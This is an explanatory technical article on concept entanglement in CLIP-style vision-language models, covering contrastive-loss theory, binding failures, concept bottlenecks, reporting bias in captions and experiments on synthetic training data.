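# Concept entanglement in CLIP-style vision-language models

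## CLIP, visual concepts and the meanings of entanglement

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a computer-vision model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. It scores how well any image matches any piece of text. People use that score to sort photographs into classes such as "zebra" or "giraffe". They also use it to look for visual features, or concepts, that several classes can share, such as stripes, a long neck or a yellow beak.

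Concept entanglement is a loose name for several faults in that second use. In the central one, concept-class entanglement, the model's score for a concept depends on the kind of object in the image, not only on whether the concept is visible. For example, the model may give "stripes" a high score for a zebra whose stripes are out of the frame. The problem concerns CLIP-style models in general, which are pairs of image and text encoders trained together to give matching images and captions similar vectors.

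### How CLIP works

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and the text encoder does the same for a phrase or sentence. Both vectors lie in one shared space, so a picture and a sentence can be compared directly. The measure is cosine similarity. With u for the image's vector and v for the text's:

score(image, text) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

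The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the web by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 query terms, taking up to 20,000 pairs per term. They first trained a network to predict the words of each caption, but it learned too slowly. They then chose the easier task of matching each image in a large batch to its whole text, using a loss that rewards high similarity for the true pairs and low similarity for the rest. Nobody labelled individual concepts such as stripes or necks in the images, so whatever CLIP learned about them came from the captions that happened to accompany the pictures.

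CLIP can classify images without further training. A user writes one caption per class ("a photo of a zebra", "a photo of a giraffe"), encodes them all, and picks the class whose caption scores highest against the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples from the target dataset. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures.

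The wording of the prompt affects accuracy somewhat. Using the template "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare label raised accuracy by 1.3 points, which Radford and colleagues attribute to web captions usually being sentences rather than single words. A bare label can also be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for construction cranes and the birds called cranes.

The procedure picks the sentence on the list that best matches the image, but it has no threshold above which a thing counts as present. The lack of a threshold hardly affects a choice between "zebra" and "giraffe", but it matters a good deal when deciding whether stripes are present at all.

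### Asking for a concept

The text encoder accepts any text, so a user can also enter the name of a concept, such as "stripes". The concept score is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the vector of that text.

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, built a classifier on this idea. Their example was "to find a tiger, look for its stripes". They had GPT-3, a language model, list the visible features of each class, scored the image against every feature, and averaged:

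s(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) · Σ φ(d, x), summed over the descriptors d in D(c)

Here D(c) is the list of descriptors for class c, and φ(d, x) is CLIP's score for descriptor d on image x. With the smallest model they tried, ImageNet accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.0%. They also offered the individual scores as an explanation of each classification, for example that CLIP labeled an image a tiger because of its stripes and not its tail.

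That reading assumes that the score for "stripes" tracks visible stripes, and the accuracy gain is weak evidence for it. Menon and Vondrick kept the class name in the text they gave the encoder, as in "tiger, which has stripes". They did so because a descriptor's meaning can depend on the class (a mouse's "long tail" is shorter than an elephant's "short tail"), but the class name may then determine most of the score. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which replacing the descriptors with random words gave the same accuracy, as long as the class name was kept. In the paper's own measurements, accuracy collapses when the descriptors are used without the class name.

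Menon and Vondrick found some evidence on the other side. They added pictures of two things that became famous only after CLIP's training, the game Wordle and the container ship *Ever Given*. Searching by description found all the pictures in the top ten results, while searching by name found none of the Wordle pictures and 10% of the ship's. CLIP could hardly have relied on a familiar class name there, so it must have used some information in the descriptions. However, the test set was tiny, and a description of a ship or a word game includes much more than one isolated feature.

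### Concepts, classes and the zebra's stripes

In this literature, a class is the label a classifier is supposed to output, and a concept is a nameable feature that helps the classifier choose that label. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction and notes that in most implementations the concepts are components of the class. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) uses "concept" more broadly, for objects as well as their attributes and the relationships between them, so "zebra" would also be a concept. The narrower sense is more useful here because entanglement is about the relation between a feature and the kind of thing that has it.

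Stripes occur on zebras, tigers and shirts. A model that had learned "stripes" as a separate concept would respond to stripes equally well on all of them, and would not respond when there were none. A model that had learned "stripes" as roughly another word for zebra would give a high "stripes" score to a close-up of a zebra's dark muzzle and a lower one to a striped shirt. The high score for the muzzle is a concept hallucination, meaning that the model scores a concept highly when it isn't visible in the image.

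A zebra's stripes are bold and cover the whole animal, while a shirt's may be faint, so the zebra could score higher for stripes even if the model recognizes them equally well in both classes. More informative comparisons keep the class fixed and remove the feature, or change the class and keep the feature as similar as possible.

Zebras do have stripes, so associating the two is useful when a system has to guess what the hidden half of a zebra looks like. The association becomes a problem when someone treats the concept score as a measure of what the image shows.

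### Three problems under one name

Concept-class entanglement concerns when a model responds, but *DEAL* (Li, Ma and Peng, 2024) uses "entanglement" to describe where it responds. The paper calls a model's explanations entangled when the heatmaps for different concepts of one object highlight the same region, and finds that CLIP's often do. On a foxhound, for example, the heatmaps for "floppy ears" and "white chest" should highlight different parts of the dog.

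A model's heatmaps can be entangled even when its scores are not. For example, the heatmap for "long neck" might cover a whole giraffe, while the score for "long neck" still drops, as it should, whenever the neck leaves the frame. Some overlap between heatmaps is also correct, since a zebra's stripes and body occupy the same pixels.

Scenes with several objects cause a different problem, which researchers usually call a binding failure, in which the model detects the attributes but not which object each belongs to. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) give the example of an orange square next to a blue triangle, which CLIP often matches to the caption "a blue square and an orange triangle". When they tested CLIP on choosing between correct and swapped captions in three synthetic datasets, it was right 56%, 51% and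 50% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, supply exact definitions. They treat an object as a combination of concept values, such as (red, square), and a scene as a collection of objects. A model has concept recognition if, for every scene x and every kind of concept (colour, say), all the values present outscore all the values absent:

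min s(x, v) over values v present > max s(x, v′) over values v′ absent

Object recognition applies the same inequality to whole objects instead of single values, so "red square" must score higher than "blue square" if only the red square is present. Binding requires the inequality to hold for both single values and whole objects.

These definitions distinguish two kinds of error. If CLIP scores "striped" above "plain" for a zebra's muzzle, it fails at concept recognition. If it swaps the colours of two objects, it fails at object recognition, even when it ranks every individual colour and shape correctly. Uselis and colleagues describe CLIP as reliable on individual concepts and poor at combining them, but their examples use colours and shapes that combine freely. A red square is no more typical than a blue one, so there is little association between concept and class for CLIP to learn. Its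 reliability on these examples is therefore weak evidence that it can recognise stripes independently of zebras.

Concept-class entanglement is too strong a link between a concept and a class across the training data, while a binding failure is too weak a link between a concept and a particular object in a particular image. Because these are different links, CLIP can have both problems at once.

*When are Lemons Purple?* (Yamada, Tang and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP on 494 images, each made by placing photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side. CLIP had to complete a sentence such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is [mask]" with one of five colours. Its accuracy was almost perfect when the picture contained a single object, but below chance when it contained two. With two objects, CLIP chose the colour of the other object in about 80% of cases, for example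 purple for a lemon beside an eggplant.

Their explanation is that CLIP compares two unordered bags of concepts. The word "lemon" already accounts for the yellow in the picture, because the two are so closely associated. The eggplant is still unaccounted for, and "purple" matches it best. CLIP makes errors because it binds colours to objects only loosely, and the close association between an object and its typical colour determines which error it makes.

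This is an inference from the errors, but a second experiment supports it. Yamada and colleagues generated images of fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon and a green eggplant. CLIP no longer favoured the other object's colour and chose between the two colours more or less at random. When an oddly coloured object appeared alone, accuracy was still about 80%. CLIP can evidently recognise a red lemon's colour, at least when nothing else is in the picture, so the tie between a concept and its usual class is strong but not absolute.

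### Saliency maps, linear probes and concept bottlenecks

Researchers study these faults with a few tools besides the raw score. One is the saliency map, a heatmap of the image regions that an explanation method identifies as contributing to a score. Many methods compute the map from derivatives, which measure how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. The map shows where the contributing regions are, but not which of their features mattered. Li and colleagues point out that a map highlighting the right object does not show whether the model relied on the object's texture or its colour. *Caption-Driven Explainability* (2025) raises the same problem for images where a misleading feature overlaps a relevant one.

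A linear probe tests what information a vector contains. The researcher freezes the encoder, collects its vectors for many images, and trains a linear classifier to predict a property from them, such as the colour of the cube in a scene with a cube and a cylinder. If the probe succeeds on combinations that were not in its training data, the vector contains information about the property in an easily readable form. CLIP's own comparison with text may not use that information, so a probe can succeed where the concept score fails.

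The zebra's stripes come from an ancestor of this work, older than CLIP. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to know how far an ordinary image classifier's "zebra" output depended on stripes. They collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets by the network's internal activations. The direction perpendicular to the dividing boundary is the concept activation vector, v. For each zebra picture they then computed the directional derivative

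S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) stands for the activations and h for the network's zebra output. If S(x) is positive, a small push towards "striped" makes "zebra" more likely. Their method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), reports the fraction of zebra pictures for which this holds. They repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, to weed out meaningless vectors. "Striped" survived as the most important of the textures they tried for zebras, and "dotted" dropped out in a layer where it had at first scored high.

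TCAV measures whether "zebra" depends on stripes, whereas in concept-class entanglement the response to "stripes" depends on the zebra. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) use "concept entanglement" to mean that the vector for one concept also encodes another, as when a vector labelled "striped" also encodes red. They trained networks on artificial images of coloured shapes. When all combinations were equally common, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When only triangles could be red, the two vectors became slightly similar, and when red and triangle always occurred together, they were nearly the same vector.

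In the version where only triangles were red, TCAV rated red as important for the class "striped triangles", even though colour is not part of that class's definition. The network had classified all 2,374 striped-triangle test images correctly, so it probably was not using red.

CLIP can produce a vector for a concept from a few words, which removed the need to collect example pictures for each one. *Text2Concept* (Moayeri, 2023) extended this to vision models trained without text by mapping their vectors into CLIP's space.

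It also changed the concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts named concepts and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested the design on identifying bird species and grading osteoarthritis. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) notes that part of the design's appeal is that an expert can correct a wrongly predicted concept, such as "yellow beak", and the class prediction changes accordingly.

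The original design needed concept labels for every training image, which are expensive. Many later versions use CLIP's concept scores instead, and researchers are still building on the idea. Ozdemir (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero shot Predictions Through Concepts*, uses concepts to explain CLIP's own class predictions. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that concept labels taken from CLIP are only as reliable as CLIP. If any zebra raises the score for "stripes", even when its stripes aren't visible, the bottleneck will still tend to output "zebra" correctly, so its accuracy won't reveal that the stated reason was wrong.

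## Theory: what the contrastive objective rewards

CLIP learns only by matching images to their captions, with no separate task of detecting visual features such as stripes. Stripes matter in training only as far as they help to identify the right caption, and we can work out fairly precisely from the loss function how far that is.

### The InfoNCE loss

The loss, InfoNCE, comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who used it to predict the later part of a signal, such as speech, from the earlier part. CLIP uses a two-way version. For a batch of N image-caption pairs:

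L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ { ln [ exp(s(xᵢ, yᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(xᵢ, yₖ)/τ) ] + ln [ exp(s(xᵢ, yᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(xₖ, yᵢ)/τ) ] }

Here xᵢ is the i-th image, yᵢ is its caption, and s is their cosine similarity. Both i and k run from 1 to N. The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for image xᵢ, among all N captions. The second is the probability it assigns to the correct image for caption yᵢ, among all N images. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so it approaches zero as the probabilities approach 1.

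The remaining symbol, τ, is the temperature, a positive number that controls how much a small difference in similarity counts. Radford and colleagues let the model learn τ during training, starting from 0.07, and capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100. At that cap, a difference of 0.01 between two captions' cosine similarities changes the odds between them by a factor of about 2.7.

### The ideal score

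Suppose an image x comes with one true caption and N−1 captions from other images. The true caption follows p(y | x), the distribution of captions that people write for that image. The others follow p(y), the distribution of captions in general. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the i-th caption is the true one is

P(i) = r(x, yᵢ) / Σₖ r(x, yₖ), where r(x, y) = p(y | x) / p(y)

The model's own probability has the same form, with exp(s/τ) in place of r. The loss is lowest when the two agree, which requires exp(s/τ) to be proportional to r. The ideal score is therefore

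s*(x, y)/τ = ln [ p(y | x) / p(y) ] + constant

This logarithm is known as pointwise mutual information. It is positive when the image makes the caption more likely than usual, and negative when it makes the caption less likely. Van den Oord and colleagues point out that the ideal score doesn't depend on the number of wrong candidates, so a larger batch doesn't change it.

A concept score is useful only if it can be compared across images, which requires the constant to be the same for every image. If CLIP were trained only to pick captions for images, it could add any amount to all of one image's scores without affecting the loss. Comparing a zebra with a shirt on the word "striped" would then be meaningless. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi et al., 2025) proves that one-way training allows this kind of shift. CLIP is also trained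 to pick images for captions, which prevents it. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki et al., 2024) gives the optimum of the two-way loss with a single constant for all pairs.

That last constant is one reason CLIP has no natural threshold for "present". Ryu and colleagues show that adding a "none of these" option to the loss would determine the constant, so that a score of zero would mean the image makes the text neither more nor less likely. In their experiments, the change didn't improve performance on later tasks. The score still wouldn't detect stripes, because it would measure how much the image changes the likelihood of a caption.

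The ideal score measures how much more likely a text is as a caption, given the image. A stripe detector would instead estimate the probability that stripes are visible. The two agree only where people mention stripes when they can see them and not otherwise. *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes CLIP as an estimate of the joint distribution of images and texts. On that view, a model that reproduces the habits of caption writers is doing what it was trained to do.

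### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. They describe a million image-caption pairs and how often each group's captions contain the word "striped".

| Photos | Number | Captions with "striped" | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras, stripes visible | 1,800 | 20% | 4.8 |
| Zebras, stripes hidden | 200 | 15% | 4.5 |
| Other striped things | 8,000 | 10% | 4.1 |
| Everything else | 990,000 | 0.05% | −1.2 |

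In total, 1,685 captions contain the word, a base rate of about 0.17%. Leaving out the constant, the ideal score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a group's rate to the base rate. For zebras with hidden stripes, that is ln(0.15 / 0.001685), or about 4.5.

A close-up of a zebra's muzzle thus scores higher for "striped" than a striped shirt does, although only the shirt shows any stripes. This is a concept hallucination, even though the model has made no mistake. It happens because the writers in the example often describe the animal rather than the photograph, as a zoo's web page might.

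The base rate is the same for every image, so the ranking of images depends only on the caption rates. The muzzle outranks the shirt as long as writers use "striped" for a larger percentage of hidden-stripe zebras than of shirts. If the rate for hidden-stripe zebras fell from 15% to 5%, their score would drop to 3.4 and the shirt would rank higher. The shirt would also rank higher if writers mentioned its stripes as often as a zebra's, 20% of the time, because its score would then be 4.4 and the muzzle's 4.1.

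Removing zebra photos would not reverse the order. Deleting nine tenths of them at random would lower the base rate and raise every score by the same amount. For an ideal model, then, what creates the problem is how people caption zebras, and the number of zebras is irrelevant. (For a model that falls short of the ideal, the number can matter, since rare images contribute little to the loss.)

The example treats a prompt as the event that a caption contains the word. But y is a complete text, and very few captions are just "striped", so the score for that prompt depends on how the text encoder generalises from longer captions. The example assumes that this score matches the one for the event that a caption contains "striped". It also assumes that every photo in a group has the same chance of having a caption with that word.

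### One vector for a whole caption

Because CLIP matches each image to its caption as a whole, the loss depends on nothing but the similarities between whole-image and whole-caption vectors.

Suppose that stripes and zebras always occurred together in the training data, in both pictures and captions. One model might represent "striped" and "zebra" by two separate directions in its vector space, while another might use a single direction for the combination. Both could give every training pair the same score and therefore have the same loss, so the objective would not reward separating the two concepts. The models would differ on a striped shirt, but the training data would contain none.

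The loss also doesn't reward giving a concept its own coordinate. Rotating all the image and text vectors together leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so the loss can't favour an arrangement in which, say, the tenth coordinate stands for stripes.

If zebras and stripes don't always appear together, separating them lowers the loss, but possibly by very little. In a version of the invented example with accurate captions, "striped" appears for only 0.05% of the zebras whose stripes are hidden, and an ideal model would give those zebras a score of −1.2. A cruder image encoder that recognises zebras but can't tell whether their stripes are showing would minimise its loss by scoring every zebra by the average rate, 18%, which gives 4.7. The muzzle would again score higher than the shirt, which gets 4.1.

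According to Uesaka and colleagues, the lowest possible loss (for very large batches, and leaving out a term for batch size) is minus the mutual information, which is the average of the pointwise values over real pairs. By this measure, the crude encoder in the example keeps more than 99% of the reduction in loss that the word "striped" makes possible. Accurate captions are therefore not enough by themselves. Cases that separate the concept from the class also have to be common enough that learning the difference noticeably lowers the loss.

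Captions may also omit a concept. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyse a model in which an image has several properties, such as shape and colour, and the caption omits some and misstates others. They prove that under certain assumptions the best encoders depend only on the properties that captions state reliably. An omitted property can still be predicted from the vector, but only through its correlation with the stated ones.

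They tested this on simulated data with ten properties by training the encoders and then trying to recover each property from the vectors. They recovered the stated properties almost perfectly and the omitted ones hardly at all when the properties were independent. When the properties were correlated, they could also partly recover some of the omitted ones. This suggests that if captions named zebras but never mentioned stripes, a vector would represent "striped" only through its correlation with "zebra", which would be a pure form of concept-class entanglement.

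The proof doesn't quite apply to CLIP. Instead of comparing each pair with others in the batch, Cai and colleagues use a term that rewards spreading the vectors out, and they note that the two losses may have different optima. They also give the encoder exactly as many output dimensions as there are reliably stated properties, which nobody could arrange for captions from the web. Their simulation uses a contrastive loss, which makes the conclusion more credible for CLIP, but it still matches the number of dimensions to the number of properties.

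### Whether the geometry rules out separation

*Is CLIP ideal?* argues that the problem has a more fundamental cause than the training data. It lists four requirements for a space of unit vectors compared by cosine similarity: representing basic content, binding attributes to objects, representing spatial relations, and representing negation. The abstract claims that no two of the four can be met at once, but the proofs show only that representing basic content conflicts with each of the other three.

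The proof for attributes starts with generous assumptions. The encoders are perfect, the objects are mutually exclusive, and each object has one representative image. An image of two objects, x and y, should be close to both and far from all other objects. The paper turns this into a maximisation, assumes that the vectors of all the objects roughly cancel out, and finds that the best place for the image is the rescaled sum

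i(x, y) = (i(x) + i(y)) / ‖i(x) + i(y)‖

where i(·) is the vector of an image. Next come the attributes. Pictures of a red car and a black car should be more alike than pictures of a car and a ball, so an attribute may move the vector only slightly. The paper assumes that it moves along the vector of the attribute's name:

i(xₐ) = (1 − δ) i(x) + p t(a)

Here xₐ is object x with attribute a, t(a) is the text vector for a, δ is a small number, and p is the quantity that keeps the vector's length at 1. If "red" is equally related to cars and balls, p is the same for both. The vectors for a red car and a black ball then add up to the same total as those for a black car and a red ball, so the two scenes match any caption equally well.

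This proves less than the paper claims, because the maximisation is a stronger requirement than the conditions it is supposed to represent. Those conditions are inequalities: the right object name must outscore a wrong one, and the two swapped scenes must have different vectors. An encoder could shift each scene's vector slightly away from the sum, in a direction that records which colour belongs to which object. If the shift is small enough, every inequality still holds. The paper checks that adding random noise makes little difference, but an encoder that had learned binding would add a systematic shift. Probing experiments also provide evidence that dual encoders can learn binding.

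The sum may still describe CLIP's behaviour reasonably well in practice. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, *Is CLIP ideal?* finds that an image's similarity to the name of each object in it falls as the number of objects rises. Beyond six to eight objects, images of random noise score about as high. The paper also tests a scoring method that compares every word of the caption with every patch of the image and passes the resulting grid to a small trained network. Accuracy rose from 63% to 96% on a test of object colours, where guessing gives 50%, and from 20% to 40% on a harder binding test, where guessing gives 25%. These gains show that the patches and words contain usable information that the usual score misses, though a single vector might also be able to contain it.

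The proof doesn't address concept-class entanglement, because it deliberately picks objects for which the attribute is neutral, such as cars and balls for "red", and so leaves out pairs like zebras and stripes. A small example shows that cosine similarity allows this pair to be separated. Let a zebra with visible stripes have the vector (0.8, 0, 0.6), a zebra with hidden stripes (1, 0, 0), and a striped shirt (0, 0.8, 0.6). Give the word "striped" the vector (0, 0, 1). All four vectors have length 1. The two striped images score 0.6 on "striped" and the hidden-stripe zebra scores 0, while the two zebras remain more similar to each other (0.8) than either is to the shirt. If CLIP entangles stripes with zebras, the explanation must therefore lie in what it learned.

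### Conditions for separating concepts

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SmartCLIP*, give a more hopeful result, with conditions under which a model can recover separate concepts from captions that mix them. They represent an image's content by a list of numbers z, in which one or more entries belong to each concept. A caption mentions only part of the content, so its content is

z_text = m ⊙ z

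where m is a mask of ones and zeros and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Their example is a photo of a teddy bear on a chair with a pen. If the entries stand for bear, chair and pen, a caption about the bear and the pen has the mask (1, 0, 1), and one about the bear and the chair has (1, 1, 0). Ordinary CLIP training pulls the same image vector towards both captions, and Xie and colleagues argue that this can make it lose the chair and the pen. Their model instead predicts a mask from each caption and compares the caption only with the selected part of the image vector. It also keeps the masks as small as possible.

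The theorem has two main conditions. First, the processes that turn content into images and captions must be smooth and reversible, so that no content is lost. Second, any content and any mask that occur in the data must also occur together. For example, a bear of any shape must have some chance of getting a caption that mentions the bear and some chance of getting one that doesn't. If both conditions hold, the model can recover the part of z belonging to any caption, and to any union or intersection of captions. The two teddy bear captions have only "bear" in common, so the model can isolate the bear even if no caption mentions it alone.

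The same rule indicates which captions would help with stripes. The captions "striped zebra" and "striped shirt" intersect in "striped", so the theorem covers that concept. The captions "striped zebra" and "zebra" are not enough, because their unions and intersections yield only the zebra, with or without stripes. For the theorem to cover stripes, the data needs captions that mention them on something else. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model might succeed without it, though this isn't guaranteed.

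Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the second condition can fail when some images have far fewer captions than others. Their model of captioning has a bigger problem with the zebra example. It assumes that captions only leave things out, so it can't represent a caption that says "striped" when no stripes are visible. Cai and colleagues allow false statements but assume that errors are independent of the image's content. That assumption fails here, because people who call a zebra's muzzle striped do so because the animal is a zebra. Neither theorem therefore covers the captioning habit that causes the hallucination in the worked example.

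The experiments offer some indirect support for the masks. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on about a million images with long captions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of images for which the model ranked the right caption first from 78% to 94% on long captions, but lowered it from 52% to 37% on short COCO captions. Fine-tuning with the masks raised it to 99% on long captions and 62% on short ones. This fits the idea that matching whole long captions fuses the concepts in them. However, finding the right caption is a different task from scoring a hidden feature correctly, and a model can improve at it for other reasons.

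### From the ideal score to trained encoders

Real encoders don't reach the ideal score that these results describe. Uesaka and colleagues give two reasons. Training a neural network may not find the best solution, and a vector of limited length can't express every pattern of scores. If each vector has d numbers, a table of scores between images and captions can have a rank (the number of independent patterns in the table) of at most d + 1, counting the constant. The ideal table may need a much higher rank. Uesaka and colleagues propose giving each image and text a weighted set of vectors, which can in principle approximate the ideal score as closely as desired.

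Errors in the scores that are too small to harm classification can still matter for concepts. In the same paper, if every score is within Δ of the ideal, a simple classifier built from the scores has a loss at most 2Δ higher than with ideal scores. But in the invented example, the muzzle and the shirt are only 0.4 apart, so errors of slightly more than 0.2 in opposite directions would be enough to reverse their order. An imperfect encoder could therefore show more or less entanglement than the captions imply.

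Some theory comes closer to trained models. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025) builds on a result about the encoders that minimise CLIP's loss on a finite training set. These encoders are "approximately sufficient", meaning roughly that their vectors keep nearly all the information that an image and its caption carry about each other. The guarantee still assumes that training finds the minimum, and it covers only information about captions. An encoder could therefore satisfy it while discarding whether a zebra's stripes are visible, if captions hardly depend on that.

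The loss also doesn't directly constrain scores for images and texts that are absent from the training data. Many tests of concepts use such inputs, including one-word prompts and pictures edited to remove a feature. Scores on these inputs depend on how the two networks generalise, which the formula for the ideal score can't predict.

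## Training-data experiments: how captions and co-occurrence shape the tie

The ideal score depends on how often captions mention a feature, both when the image shows it and when it doesn't. Researchers have estimated these rates by counting words in web captions. They have also trained small models on artificial captions, changing one captioning habit at a time to see how each change affects what the model learns.

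### What web captions mention

People rarely write down what a reader would assume anyway, a habit known as reporting bias. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-text pairs, for captions that count things, place them in space or time, or deny something. They checked 100 examples of each kind by hand. By their estimate, only 0.1% of the captions contain a negation that describes the picture, while 3.2% contain the word "black". A caption like "zebra, stripes not visible" must therefore be extremely rare. Because CLIP's training captions almost never state that a feature is missing, the model has to infer this from captions that don't mention the feature.

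More data doesn't help much, because captions in a larger crawl of the web reflect the same habits. Kamath and colleagues found that neither larger datasets nor larger models produced skills such as counting and spatial reasoning by default. Changing the instructions given to caption writers had a clearer effect on the captions. For the same COCO photographs, two sets of more demanding instructions produced two to three times as many counts and spatial descriptions as COCO's own.

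Reporting bias also affects ordinary attributes. *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) found that the colour word most often directly before "banana" in LAION-2B was "green", and before "swan" it was "black". Some of these counts probably reflect set phrases such as "black swan", but the pattern fits people naming a colour when it is unusual. If they treat "striped" the same way, they'll mention stripes more often for shirts than for zebras. The striped shirt would then outrank the zebra's muzzle, the reverse of the invented example in the theory section. So the direction of the error may differ between concepts.

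Kamath and colleagues don't expect rare colour-object pairs to be much of a problem. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other. By the same reasoning, "long neck" should be harder, since a giraffe's neck doesn't look much like a bottle's.

### The feature that captions always name

A zebra caption usually names the animal and only sometimes its stripes. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, studied what this difference does to the vectors. They measured a model's bias towards objects as

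MOAD = ½ · mean over objects (sim⁺ − sim⁻) − ½ · mean over attributes (sim⁺ − sim⁻)

where sim⁺ is the average similarity between images that share an object (or attribute) and sim⁻ the average between images that don't. A positive value means that a shared object makes two images more alike than a shared attribute does. Most of the CLIP-style models they measured had positive values.

Overall word frequency can't explain this, because attribute words are more common than object words in LAION-2B. Schrodi and colleagues suspected that the cause was how often a caption names something when the picture shows it. They tested this with a dataset of handwritten digits that vary in colour, size, thickness and other factors, on which they trained five models. Each model's captions always named one factor, plus another chosen at random. Each model became biased towards the factor that its captions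 always named, whether that was the digit or another factor such as colour. The image encoder processes the picture without the caption, so it gives most weight to the details that captions nearly always include.

This result is causal, but it doesn't by itself show concept-class entanglement, because "zebra" could dominate a vector that still has a small, separate component for stripes. Schrodi and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's object bias and its accuracy at recognising attributes. Models that were better at recognising objects tended to be better at recognising attributes too.

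They also trained three models on real web captions, either complete or cut to a half or a quarter of their length. Shorter captions pushed the image and text vectors further apart in the shared space. This confirms that incomplete captions affect models trained on real data, though it shows an effect on the distance between vectors rather than on object bias.

### Binding in models trained on artificial captions

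*Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP* (Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox, 2025) extends the digit dataset to scenes with two objects. In this version, MADMAN, each digit has a colour, size, thickness and rotation, and may have a swelling or fractures, giving 504 attribute combinations. One or two digits are placed in random cells of a three-by-three grid. The caption lists some of each digit's attributes before its name, something like "large red 3 and small blue 7".

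To find realistic settings, they annotated 100 image-caption pairs from CC12M, a web dataset. About 95% of the images had several objects, and captions mentioned around 60% of the objects present. The average object got only 0.57 attributes. About 90% of the images had a salient object, one that stands out to a viewer. MADMAN imitates saliency by putting one digit in the central cell and always naming it first.

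The researchers trained small CLIP models from scratch, three for each setting. At test time, a model saw two digits and chose between the correct caption and one that swapped an attribute between the digits, so guessing gives 50%. They counted only images for which the model had recognised the attribute on both digits, so the remaining errors were binding errors.

Models trained on realistic data performed close to chance. The best training data tested had two digits in every image, both mentioned in every caption, an average of 3.5 attributes per digit and no saliency bias. The table shows the results of starting from these settings and making one property realistic at a time.

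| Training data | Colour | Size | Rotation | Mean of all six attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 95% | 91% | 92% | 83% |
| Two digits in 95% of images | 84% | 93% | 94% | 82% |
| Both digits in 60% of captions | 96% | 95% | 94% | 84% |
| 0.57 attributes per digit | 51% | 60% | 54% | 55% |
| Salient digit in 90% of images | 56% | 57% | 62% | 57% |
| All four realistic | 50% | 54% | 51% | 52% |

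In Gurung and colleagues' results, low attribute density lowers accuracy at least as much as saliency, which they emphasise as a likely key obstacle. Leaving the second digit out of 40% of captions did no harm when captions were denser. It mattered more with sparser captions of 1.8 attributes per digit, where accuracy rose steadily as more captions described both digits.

The saliency result is also narrower than its name suggests. Every caption in that row of the table still describes both digits, so the damage must come from the central digit nearly always being named first, not from captioners ignoring the less striking object. Gurung and colleagues suggest that the model can then do well enough by representing the salient digit's attributes without binding them to it.

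They attribute the effect of attribute density to how a model finds the right caption in a batch. If captions include few attributes, the model can usually find the right one by checking which digits and colours are present, because no other image in the batch has the same ones in a different arrangement. The model can also succeed without binding when captions include very many attributes, because the list of digits and attributes is then nearly unique. Accordingly, binding accuracy peaked at about 3.5 attributes per digit and fell beyond that. Increasing the density from 1.8 to 3.5 raised accuracy on colour from 70% to 95% but barely changed it for most other attributes. Colour has seven possible values, more than any other attribute, so it identifies images well even without binding.

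Larger batches hardly helped, even though they contain more near-identical scenes and so should help on this account. With realistic data, increasing the batch size from 16 to 256 left average accuracy at 52%, and a larger embedding alone gave 53%. The two together reached 59%, with 74% for rotation and 65% for size, so the claim that scaling didn't enable binding at all is slightly overstated. With ideal data, the same larger model and batch reached at least 98% on every attribute, which shows that the architecture and the loss permit binding.

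Another popular remedy is NegCLIP, which adds wrong captions made by swapping words in the right one. On realistic data it raised the average to 67%, or 69% when the researchers also added hard negative images. Better data without NegCLIP gave 83%. Gurung and colleagues propose changing the captions instead, for example by occasionally leaving out the salient object.

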